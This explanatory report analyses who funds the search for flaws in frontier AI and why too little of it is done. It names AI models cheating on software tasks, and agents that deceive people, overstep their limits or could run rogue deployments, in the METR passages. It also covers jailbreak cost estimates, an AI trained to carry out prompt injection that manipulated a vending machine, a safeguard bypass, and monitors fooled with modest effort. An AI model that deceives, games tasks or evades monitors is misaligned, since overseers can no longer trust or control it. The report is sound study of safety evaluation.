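# Who pays to discover flaws in frontier AI systems, and why underprovision persists

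## What counts as a flaw, and why information about it is hard to pay for

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Their developers, the companies that train and sell them, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These models reach the public with flaws that their developers did not intend and may not know about. Looking for these flaws costs money because it requires skilled people, computing time and access to the model. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail so that someone can record or repair the failure. Developers employ their own red teams, hire outside organizations to test their models, and offer bounties, which are payments promised in advance for reporting a flaw that meets published conditions. Governments and charities fund some of the remaining work.

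Much of the benefit of finding a flaw goes to people who didn't pay for the search. If a tester finds that a model will help with a chemical weapon and the developer fixes the flaw, the possible victims gain the most. In standard economic theory, this leads to too little searching. How far this holds for frontier AI depends partly on the type of flaw.

### Three kinds of flaw

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a shared reporting system, defines a "flaw" as any condition or behavior of an AI system that allows a breach of a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. The definition is deliberately broad and includes problems that have not yet hurt anyone, whereas an "incident" is an event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation. Jailbreaks, dangerous capabilities and misalignment all count as flaws, but buying information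 about one is very different from buying information about another.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards exist to block, and a universal jailbreak works on a whole class of harmful requests. Some are very cheap to find. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) describes a toolkit that automatically recombined known attack techniques and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models. FAR.AI, a nonprofit, then estimated what an attacker with the same toolkit would spend to find one universal jailbreak, defined as an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58 across every domain tested and $24 for cyberattacks alone. The testers found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by this method would cost more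 than $14,000. These figures measure difficulty and are not market prices. They also assume a low-effort attacker; for some models, expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold.

Checking a jailbreak takes even less work, since the developer can run the same prompts and read the output, but someone still has to judge that output. Rehse, Valet and Walter (2024), in *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models*, argue that red-teaming needs validators, separate from the red-teamers, to decide whether an output is unwanted and how severe it is. It may take a chemist, for example, to see that what looks like a weapon design is chemical nonsense.

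A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause severe harm if misused, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon. It need not be a malfunction, since the same knowledge of virology that makes a model useful to a vaccine laboratory also worries biosecurity experts. That knowledge becomes a flaw when it goes beyond what the developer has disclosed or what the developer's safety policy permits.

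Finding out whether a model has such a capability can take a lot of work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half had only ordinary internet access. The others also had frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, running without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content. The trial required a biosafety laboratory, assessors who did not know which group each participant was in, and 39 sessions of four hours each. With full attendance, the sessions would take almost 24,000 hours of participants' time. At an assumed $20 an hour, that time alone would cost nearly $480,000.

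Despite that effort, the result was partly inconclusive. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it, and the difference was not significant. So few people finished that the size of any effect remained uncertain. A pooled analysis, which the researchers added afterwards, put success with AI on a typical task at about 1.4 times the internet-only rate, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A cheaper, on-screen test can give a very different impression. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices solving biology problems on a screen were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as with only the internet. The two studies used different tasks, so they do not contradict each other, but a developer that paid for only the on-screen test would be much more alarmed than one that paid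 for only the laboratory trial.

The money here mainly buys a better decision about whether to release a model and with which safeguards. A study is worth nothing to a developer that would release the model whatever the study found, even if others would value the result. Results also go out of date. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, but its findings appeared in February 2026, after developers had released newer models. A scheme that pays only for flaws would also pay nothing for a finding of "no significant help", even though that finding is useful to the person deciding on release.

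A model is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developer and users did not want. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks more often than any other publicly available model it had tested in the same setup, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Such cheating leaves traces in the work, but a model that behaves well only when it appears to be under test would leave far fewer. METR noted the risk that future models will get better at concealing misalignment.

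Verification is therefore the expensive part. One bad transcript might reflect a confusing instruction, a quirk of wording, or a stable tendency that will reappear somewhere more important. Telling these apart takes many repeated runs, and often training records or access to the model's internals, which only the developer can provide for a closed model. An outsider may therefore have good reason to suspect a flaw but no way to prove it. Rehse and colleagues point out that testing can only estimate how likely unwanted behavior is for a given amount of effort, and can never completely rule it out, because these systems accept so many possible inputs. That limit applies to jailbreaks too, but it matters most for misalignment, where payers most want assurance that the problem is absent.

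### Who gains from a discovery

An externality is an effect of a transaction on people who are not party to it. Pollution is the standard harmful example. A standard beneficial example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, is a beekeeper whose bees pollinate a neighbor's orchard. A developer that pays a tester and fixes the flaws they find also creates a beneficial externality, because it makes strangers safer without their having to pay the developer.

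Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and if nobody can easily keep others from using it. Knowledge of a flaw fully meets the first condition, since ten developers can act on the same report as well as one can. It only partly meets the second. A developer can keep a report to itself, and Longpre and colleagues found that organizations receiving reports do not share them by default, so a person who discovers a flaw common to many systems must notify each affected developer separately. It is much harder to limit the safety that follows from a repair to those who paid for it, because a repair that prevents an epidemic also protects people who paid nothing toward the research.

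Free-riding means benefiting from a discovery that someone else paid for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, the temptation arises when each person's benefit depends mainly on what others contribute, when contributing costs a person more than their own contribution returns to them, and when one person's choice hardly affects anyone else's. In an example from *Public Goods*, two neighbors each value a radio station at 100, and the station costs 150. If they split the cost, each comes out 25 ahead. If one pays alone, the payer loses 50 and the other gains 100. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, so the station never goes on air. With AI flaws, it is more likely that some people search while the rest wait for the results. Rival developers, who share many of the same flaws, face a similar temptation.

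### Selling a secret

Even a buyer who wants to pay for a discovery has trouble doing so. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treated invention as the production of information and identified a paradox in which buyers cannot judge what information is worth until they have seen it, and then no longer need to pay for it.

Suppose a researcher tells a developer that she has a universal jailbreak and wants $50,000 for it. The developer cannot tell whether the method works, is new, or has already been blocked. If she sends the prompts, the developer can fix the model without paying her. She might instead offer a demonstration in which the developer chooses the harmful requests and she shows only the model's answers. But if the model is closed, her prompts run on the developer's own servers, where its staff may be able to read them. A misalignment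 finding is even harder to sell because a demonstration proves so little.

Arrow saw two ways to soften the paradox. The first is property rights, since an inventor with a patent can show the invention to a buyer without losing it. But a line of text that triggers a flaw in a model is unlikely to qualify for a patent, and Arrow thought legal protection could never make information fully ownable. The second is for the buyer to pay based on the average past value of information of the same class. A published bounty works much like this. The developer commits to a price for a category of flaw before anyone reveals anything, and has a reason to keep its word because it wants further reports. But averaging means that an exceptional discovery earns the same as an ordinary one in its category, and a discovery that fits no category may earn nothing.

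The form of payment also determines who bears the risk of finding nothing. Under a bounty, which pays only for results, a searcher who spends three months and finds nothing takes the loss. A contract that pays for time shifts that loss to the buyer, but it also weakens the searcher's incentive to try hard. Arrow compared this to fire insurance making people careless about fire. Payment by results is workable for jailbreaks that cost a few hundred dollars to look for, but hardly anyone would run an eight-week laboratory trial in the hope of a prize.

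Arrow concluded that a free-enterprise economy will invest too little in research because research is risky, its producers capture only part of its value, and information can serve any number of uses once it exists. He expected the shortfall to be largest for basic research, whose value lies mostly in the further discoveries it leads to. By that reasoning, explaining why a whole family of jailbreaks works should be harder to fund than finding a single working prompt. Information also does the most good when it is free to everyone, so any secrecy or exclusivity that rewards the finder keeps some people from benefiting from the finding.

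Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, reached a related result about financial markets. In their model, traders can pay a fee to learn something about the return on a risky asset. Those who pay buy when the news is good, their buying raises the price, and traders who paid nothing can then infer the news from the price. If the price revealed everything, nobody would pay the fee, but then the price would reveal nothing and the fee would be worth paying again, so the market would have no equilibrium. Random changes in the asset's supply prevent this because they also move the price, which therefore reveals only part of the news and leaves paying traders with an advantage. In equilibrium, the number of traders who pay is such that this advantage just covers the fee.

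A freely published safety evaluation resembles the fully revealing price because a business choosing between two models, an insurer or a competitor can read it without having funded it. Each therefore has a reason to wait for somebody else to pay. The analogy is imperfect, since a developer also benefits by repairing its own product, and a nonprofit such as FAR.AI is not looking for a trading advantage. But the argument does imply that buyers who care only about their own advantage will contribute little to findings that everyone can read on the same day. A delay before publication would act like the noise in the pricing model, giving whoever paid a head start.

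### A worked model of underprovision

Underprovision means that people search for flaws less than would be worthwhile for society as a whole. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) applies the idea to ordinary cybersecurity, warning that externalities may lead companies to "rational underinvestment". A company that underinvests may not be careless, because it may have counted its own losses correctly but left out losses to others.

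An illustration with invented numbers makes the gap concrete. One developer has a model with one serious flaw. If it spends x million dollars on searching, it finds the flaw before attackers do with probability 1 − e^(−x/2), so that each extra million helps less than the one before. If attackers get there first, the developer loses $10 million and other people lose $90 million. The developer's expected cost, in millions, is

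x + 10e^(−x/2).

One more dollar of searching reduces the developer's expected loss by 5e^(−x/2) dollars. The developer stops when that saving falls to one dollar, at x = 2 ln 5, or about 3.2. Counting everyone's losses replaces the 10 with 100 and moves the stopping point to x = 2 ln 50, or about 7.8.

| | Developer's choice | Society's optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on search | $3.2 million | $7.8 million |
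| Chance of finding the flaw first | 80% | 98% |
| Expected cost to the developer | $5.2 million | $8.0 million |
| Expected cost to everyone, developer included | $23.2 million | $9.8 million |

The larger search would save society $13.4 million on balance, and the developer would be $2.8 million worse off for carrying it out.

The gap in spending equals 2 ln(100/10), or about $4.6 million. It depends on the ratio of everyone's loss to the developer's own loss, and on how quickly spending on search raises the chance of finding the flaw. If a court made the developer bear half of the total harm, the developer would spend $6.4 million and find the flaw 96% of the time. The gap would close if the developer bore all the harm, or if an outside funder covered 90% of the search bill. If better tools made each dollar of searching twice as effective, the developer would find the flaw 90% of the time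 and the gap would shrink to $2.3 million.

The model also assumes that attackers will eventually find whatever the developer misses. If they had only a one-in-ten chance of doing so, the developer's expected loss would fall to $1 million and it would spend nothing, while society would still want $3.2 million of searching. The model further assumes that every flaw found is repaired. If half the repairs failed, the developer's and society's stopping points would both drop by $1.4 million, and extra searching would improve safety half as much. The smooth curve suits jailbreaks better than laboratory trials, where the first half of the budget may reveal nothing.

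A developer can also spend more on searching for flaws than is best for society. Suppose a flaw harms no outsiders, and $6 million of the developer's $10 million loss comes from customers moving to a competitor. The competitor gains what the developer loses from those customers, so society loses only $4 million, and the socially optimal spending on searching is $1.4 million. The developer would still spend $3.2 million.

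### Five views

People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about frontier AI because they question different assumptions behind it. Some think developers already have enough reason to pay, because customers, courts and regulators make the developer's own loss far more than a tenth of the total. They think governments should leave the search mostly to the companies. Others think rewards are too small and too narrow, and would raise bounties and extend them to more kinds of flaw. A third group, closer to Arrow's view, treats knowledge of flaws as a public good and would pay for the search jointly, through an industry fund or taxes.

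Critics of the current testing arrangements care less about how much testing is done than about who controls it. They argue that someone other than the developer should choose the evaluator, since a company may prefer not to learn about flaws it would then have to act on. The remaining view is that the next dollar should go to repairing flaws that testers have already reported, because discovery is not what is lacking.

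## Who pays for the search today

Developers carry out most of the testing that the public hears about. The broadest evidence comes from *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. It covers 75 public system cards, the documents that developers publish with new models to describe their abilities and risks. The paper matches each of the 519 evaluations cited in the cards to the organization that ran it and to that organization's funders. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations themselves.

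That comes to about 353 evaluations, which leaves roughly 166 for everyone else. The outside group was small. The same evaluators appeared repeatedly in different developers' cards, and some had taken money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. A small set of foundations, companies and government bodies supplied much of the funding. Even grants handed out at random would leave some funders backing several evaluators and others backing none, so the researchers compared the actual funding with chance. It was significantly more concentrated, which makes chance an unlikely explanation, but statistical significance doesn't measure how far any one funder dominates.

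We also can't tell from a count of evaluations who spends the most. An automated quiz and an eight-week laboratory trial would each count once, so the developers' share of the money could be well above or below 68%.

The mapping also depends on what evaluators and funders choose to disclose. METR (2026) sorts information about its funding, its relationships with developers and its access to unreleased models into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they use codenames. A count based on system cards will also miss tests that a developer commissions but never cites, tests of models that it uses only internally, and flaws that outsiders find after release. A developer can leave out its own tests as easily as a contractor's, so the count can understate both.

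### What developers buy from outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several leading developers, gives three reasons for bringing in outside assessors. The first is confirmation, in which an assessor reruns the developer's tests or checks the reasoning behind its conclusions. The second is robustness, in which the assessor applies its own methods or tries to break the safeguards. The third is supplementation, in which the developer buys specialist knowledge or extra staff for a busy period.

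Only the robustness work is an open-ended search for new flaws. Developers use confirmation mainly to check whether they can trust results they already have, though rerunning a test sometimes exposes a mistake in the original. The Forum warns that full replication takes substantial time and computing, and that assessors more often repeat only the results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

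OpenAI has paid for several kinds of outside work. In Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, OpenAI representative Ahmad describes a network of external red-teamers, assessments by specialists such as government institutes, and support for independent research. That support included a collaboration with Stanford on a broad set of public benchmarks, which other developers could also use.

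Commercial contractors do some of this work. Faculty, a British company with more than 400 AI specialists, works with OpenAI and Anthropic on safety, according to eWeek's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* (2026). The consulting firm Accenture agreed to buy Faculty in a deal that MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Accenture To Buy UK AI Group Faculty In Billion Dollar Deal* valued at about $1 billion. That price is a poor measure of the market for finding flaws, because Faculty has served more than 250 customers and much of its business is ordinary applied AI.

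A larger sum followed in September. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty would lead work inside Anthropic that includes red-teaming, safeguard testing and alignment assessments. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, an average of at least $200 million a year each. This is expected spending on capacity, not an order for a set number of tests. Accenture is also a business partner of Anthropic, which had earlier agreed to invest with it in a center that designs Claude-based products for Accenture's clients.

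Developers also sponsor bounties and contests. In nearly all these arrangements, the developer decides what to buy and from whom. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes this as normal for the market and discusses pooled industry funding as one alternative. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

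### Customers, cloud companies and volunteers

Large customers pay for a narrower kind of search. Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* distinguishes safety evaluations from commercial "assurance", which covers fewer capabilities and risks and which ordinary market demand can sustain. A bank, for example, will pay to learn whether a chatbot might reveal a customer's account details, but it has much less reason to pay to test whether the same model could help someone grow a virus.

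Cloud companies are in a similar position. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude through their cloud services, so a flaw in Anthropic's model can also embarrass or harm their customers. The cost of any testing they do is hard to total because it can fall under general security and purchasing budgets. Google and Microsoft also develop their own models, which makes it even harder to separate out what they spend on testing the models they sell for other companies.

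Universities or research grants often fund academics' work. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) counts academic groups among the main providers of evaluations, alongside independent laboratories and auditors. They design benchmarks, publish scores and retire outdated tests. A hobbyist who finds a jailbreak over a weekend supplies the labor and perhaps pays the subscription fee, but neither appears in anyone's accounts. Both are resources spent on the search, even if the developer gets the report for free.

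### Donors and governments

Philanthropy funds much of the work that has no obvious commercial buyer. Leicht argues that safety-minded donors let evaluators study risks further in the future than the assurance market would support. He also sees a political weakness, because some of the same donors fund policy groups that want governments to require evaluations. Opponents can accuse those groups of trying to create business for evaluators with the same funders.

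METR, for example, receives both private and government money. It lists among its supporters the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, several pooled funds and individuals. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also contributes. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers.

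Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and runs benchmarks, accepts paid work from industry but aims to charge at least what consultants would, so that its donors don't subsidize its clients. It also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares.

The published sums can't be meaningfully added together because they measure different things. METR's 2024 spending comes from its tax return, as summarized in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, while METR reported its recent fundraising in August 2026. The figure for FAR.AI, the nonprofit that estimated the cost of universal jailbreaks, comes from *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. For the two government institutes, the table gives early allocations rather than current budgets.

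| Organization | Sum | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| METR | $8.2 million | Spending in 2024 |
| METR | About $71 million | Commitments raised in the six months to August 2026 |
| FAR.AI | More than $30 million | Support from several funders |
| UK AI Security Institute | £100 million | Initial government allocation in 2023, when it was a taskforce |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million | Allocation by Congress for fiscal 2024, under its earlier name |

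METR's new commitments are more than eight times what it spent in 2024, but they may cover several years, so its annual budget has not necessarily grown eightfold. In 2024 about half of its spending went on pay, and donations supplied 99.7% of its revenue. FAR.AI's total supports more than testing, since the organization also planned to expand its alignment workshops from two a year to three.

Income of this sort can be very uneven. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article based partly on tax filings, reports that the safety research group Redwood Research had revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. Redwood drew on its reserves to spend $2.9 million that year. The filing doesn't explain the fall, which could reflect the timing of a large grant. But an evaluator that hires specialists on permanent contracts has to plan for such gaps.

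Industry has also pooled some money. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum's founding members and several philanthropists announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million, intended mainly for research on evaluating and red-teaming frontier models. The original total, which included charitable money, is small compared with what individual companies now expect to spend.

Public and charitable funding also overlap, because donors have paid for testing that a public regulator would use. Founders Pledge, which directs donors' money to charities, gave Apart Research $200,000 for a six-month task force testing AI models for manipulation. The testing was meant for the European Union's AI Office, which needed measures before its enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. A second grant supported FAR.AI's work for the same office.

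In a similar earlier case, Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, reported that British and US government institutes had used benchmarks it funded to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. A public institute's own budget can therefore understate the cost of the work behind its conclusions. Public money also goes to outside organizations such as METR, which receives support from the British institute and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

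### Payment in kind

An evaluator that takes no money from developers may still depend on them for free use of their models. METR uses "significant free tokens" from developers, who normally charge for their models by the token, a unit of text. It uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so the gift lowers its general running costs. A full account of who pays for METR's work would add the market price of those tokens to its donors' contributions.

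Access can be worth more than tokens, and donors cannot buy it elsewhere. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees got company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. Anthropic also contributes the time its staff spend explaining systems and answering questions, which they could otherwise spend on other work.

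Such access comes with terms. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers when an important finding rested on evidence they couldn't see. But other researchers can't check that evidence or build on it.

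Evaluators have tried to set common terms for these exchanges. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, the AI Evaluator Forum proposed minimum conditions in 2025 on model access, pay that depends on results, and when an evaluator should step aside because of a conflict of interest. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates.

### Who pays for tests of misalignment

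Who paid for the search in 2025 varied considerably between developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes one developer with twelve relevant tests of its own. Five measured whether a model could get around human oversight, and seven measured how well it could reason about itself and its surroundings. The only tests for deception and scheming reported in another developer's model card came from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator.

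Donors have since paid for much broader work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its supporters, describes an assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

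The donors' money would have achieved little without the developers' cooperation. METR drew on incidents that companies had reported to it privately and on information about how they train and monitor their models. One of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they could also have read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's written reasoning. METR put little weight on standard benchmarks of models' tendencies or on staged demonstrations of misalignment, which are the tests an outsider can most easily run alone.

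Developers may now spend more of their own money on such assessments, since the Accenture agreement includes alignment work. Developers have a commercial reason to look for some kinds of misalignment, such as cheating on programming tasks, because customers notice when software doesn't work. There is less reason to rely on that motive for a tendency that appears rarely, or only when nobody seems to be watching.

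### How much a small share tells us

The sums spent on outside testing are tiny by the industry's standards. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. METR's total spending that year was $8.2 million, or about one dollar for every $850 OpenAI spent on computing. Company valuations are a less useful comparison, because they reflect what investors expect a company to earn over many years, not money available for tests, but the gap is even larger. In June 2026 Fortune put Anthropic's value at $965 billion, roughly 13,600 times the commitments that METR raised that year.

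Even that comparison leaves out the largest payer, the developers, who run most of the cited evaluations themselves. METR is only one evaluator. The developers' internal spending on salaries, computing and engineering also serves other purposes. An engineer who builds a filter for dangerous requests will test it along the way, and it isn't obvious how much of that engineer's salary should count as searching for flaws.

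Even if we had the full figure and it came to 1% of computing costs, we wouldn't know whether that was too little. The right amount depends on what another dollar of searching would find and how much harm the discovery would prevent. Neither has to rise with a developer's revenue or its spending on chips. Protection can even improve while the share of spending that goes to searching falls. In the earlier worked example, the developer with better tools finds the flaw more often, yet spends $2.3 million instead of $3.2 million.

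A large share could mislead in the opposite direction if the money paid for repeated checks of the same well-known jailbreaks while nobody tested for a rarer, more serious flaw. Better evidence of underprovision would be a specific test that nobody would fund even though its likely public benefit exceeded its cost.

A shortage of specialists also limits the search. The Frontier Model Forum finds that few outside organizations can do rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models, and Barnes, METR's founder, has written that METR must compete with developers for staff. In the short run, some of any new money would go into higher salaries for the same few specialists. It would buy more searching only as more people learned to do the work, or as AI systems took over parts of it.

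## The view that developers already have reason enough to pay

In the worked example of underprovision, the developer searched too little because it bore only $10 million of a $100 million loss. People who would leave the search to developers think that developers really bear much more of the loss. A developer's customers can switch to a competitor, its reputation affects its share price, and a government can stop it from selling a model. If these pressures made the developer bear $80 million of the same loss, it would spend $7.4 million on searching, close to the social optimum of $7.8 million.

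Proponents of this view also argue that developers can search more cheaply than anyone else. A developer can test a model before release, with the safeguards on or off, and can check the training records when something odd turns up. An outsider usually works through the same interface as a paying customer. The developer also avoids Arrow's problem of selling a secret, because the company that finds the flaw is the one that wants to know about it.

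### Testing before release

Anthropic's preparations for Claude Fable 5 are a recent example. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic released Fable 5 publicly with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, only to vetted organizations for defensive work. In the month before launch, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards.

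Anthropic also ran an external bounty, which produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing, as ITPro reported. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* put the whole effort at "thousands of hours in total", a figure that included work by the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organizations and Anthropic's own teams.

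Those hours measure how much searching took place, but only loosely how much Anthropic paid for it, since taxpayers covered the government testers. The implied sum is also not large. At 5,000 hours and $200 an hour, both invented figures, the labor would cost $1 million. The staff transfers are better evidence for this view, because those engineers could have been building products for Anthropic to sell. Even so, Anthropic may have had motives other than customers and reputation. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites several sources who said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI safeguards.

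OpenAI has devoted computing power as well as people to finding flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model the company trained to attack its other models. GPT-Red specializes in prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, to turn the agent against its user. OpenAI trained GPT-Red alongside defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward for each successful attack, and the defenders earned one for resisting and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. The training used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest runs of post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from a large body of text.

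OpenAI then compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on a copy of an existing prompt-injection contest. GPT-Red succeeded against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while the humans succeeded in 13%. GPT-Red also broke into an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, where it cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and canceled another customer's order. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol. On the company's hardest direct prompt-injection test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier. It fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, but it had been trained against GPT-Red's methods.

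GPT-Red supports the claim that developers can search cheaply. Human red-teamers charge for every hour, whereas OpenAI can run GPT-Red again for only the cost of computing and use each successful attack as training data. Only the developer can use that data to retrain a closed model. But prompt injection is the sort of flaw a developer has most reason to look for, since the victim is often a paying customer. OpenAI's results don't show whether it would spend as much looking for a flaw that harmed only people who aren't its customers.

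### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way past its cybersecurity safeguards and told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

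On June 12 the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at the company told Axios. A Commerce Department letter followed at 5:21 p.m., placing export controls on both. US rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even inside the United States, so the order covered many of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening.

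Two weeks later, on June 26, the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called this a "fragile truce".

The government and Anthropic disagree about what led to the controls. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports that Sacks also accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" had led to the controls, and another person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided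 them by fixing the flaw or pausing access. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call contained no details and that the company never refused to fix anything.

They also disagree about what Amazon had found. According to Fox Business, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. A White House official told Politico, according to We Got This Covered, that the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings. Anthropic accepted that the bypass worked but called it narrow. In its tests, weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Both accounts can be partly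 right, because the agency could have confirmed that the bypass worked without showing that it gave attackers anything new.

Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers gave Fable 5 code containing known or deliberately planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems but fixed it when asked. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work and argues that any attempt to block it would make the model worse for defenders.

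Moussouris's account is the most detailed by anyone outside the companies and the government, but Anthropic chose her, and she believed she was the only outside expert to have read Amazon's report. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's report, so the letter is better evidence of what rival models could already do than of what Amazon found. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the original and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

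### What the penalty rewards

The episode shows that a reported flaw can be very expensive for a developer. Anthropic lost its newest product for more than two weeks while preparing to go public. Herrera and Nolan described the controls as an existential threat to the company. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated that the controls lowered from about 88% to 78% the chance that Anthropic would price its offering by May 21, 2027. Yet its median forecast of Anthropic's market value after the offering rose to $1.09 trillion. Investors may therefore have had less to fear than the headlines suggested, though a forecast does not measure what Anthropic lost.

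The cause of the loss matters more than its size in judging whether developers already have reason enough to pay. The government acted because other companies reported a flaw. If Anthropic's own testers had found the same bypass in May, the company could have fixed it quietly or judged it too minor to fix. Developers therefore have a reason to search for flaws before outsiders do, but also a reason to keep outsiders from searching.

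The earlier worked example can show both effects. Suppose that when the developer misses a flaw, there is an even chance that an outside tester reports it before attackers find it. If a tester reports it, the government orders the model's withdrawal, which costs the developer $50 million but prevents the attack. Otherwise attackers find the flaw, and the developer loses $10 million and other people lose $90 million, as before. The developer now spends $5.4 million on searching, up from $3.2 million when no outsiders were looking. Now suppose the developer can cheaply restrict outside testing, for example by closing accounts, so that outsiders report only a tenth of the flaws it misses.

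| | Outsiders report half of missed flaws | Outsiders report a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's spending on search | $5.4 million | $3.9 million |
| Expected cost to the developer | $7.4 million | $5.9 million |
| Expected loss to everyone else | $3.0 million | $11.6 million |

The developer saves $1.5 million by restricting outsiders and leaves everyone else $8.6 million worse off. These numbers are invented, and they leave out what customers lose when a model disappears. But they show how a large penalty for reported flaws can make it worthwhile for a developer to suppress reports.

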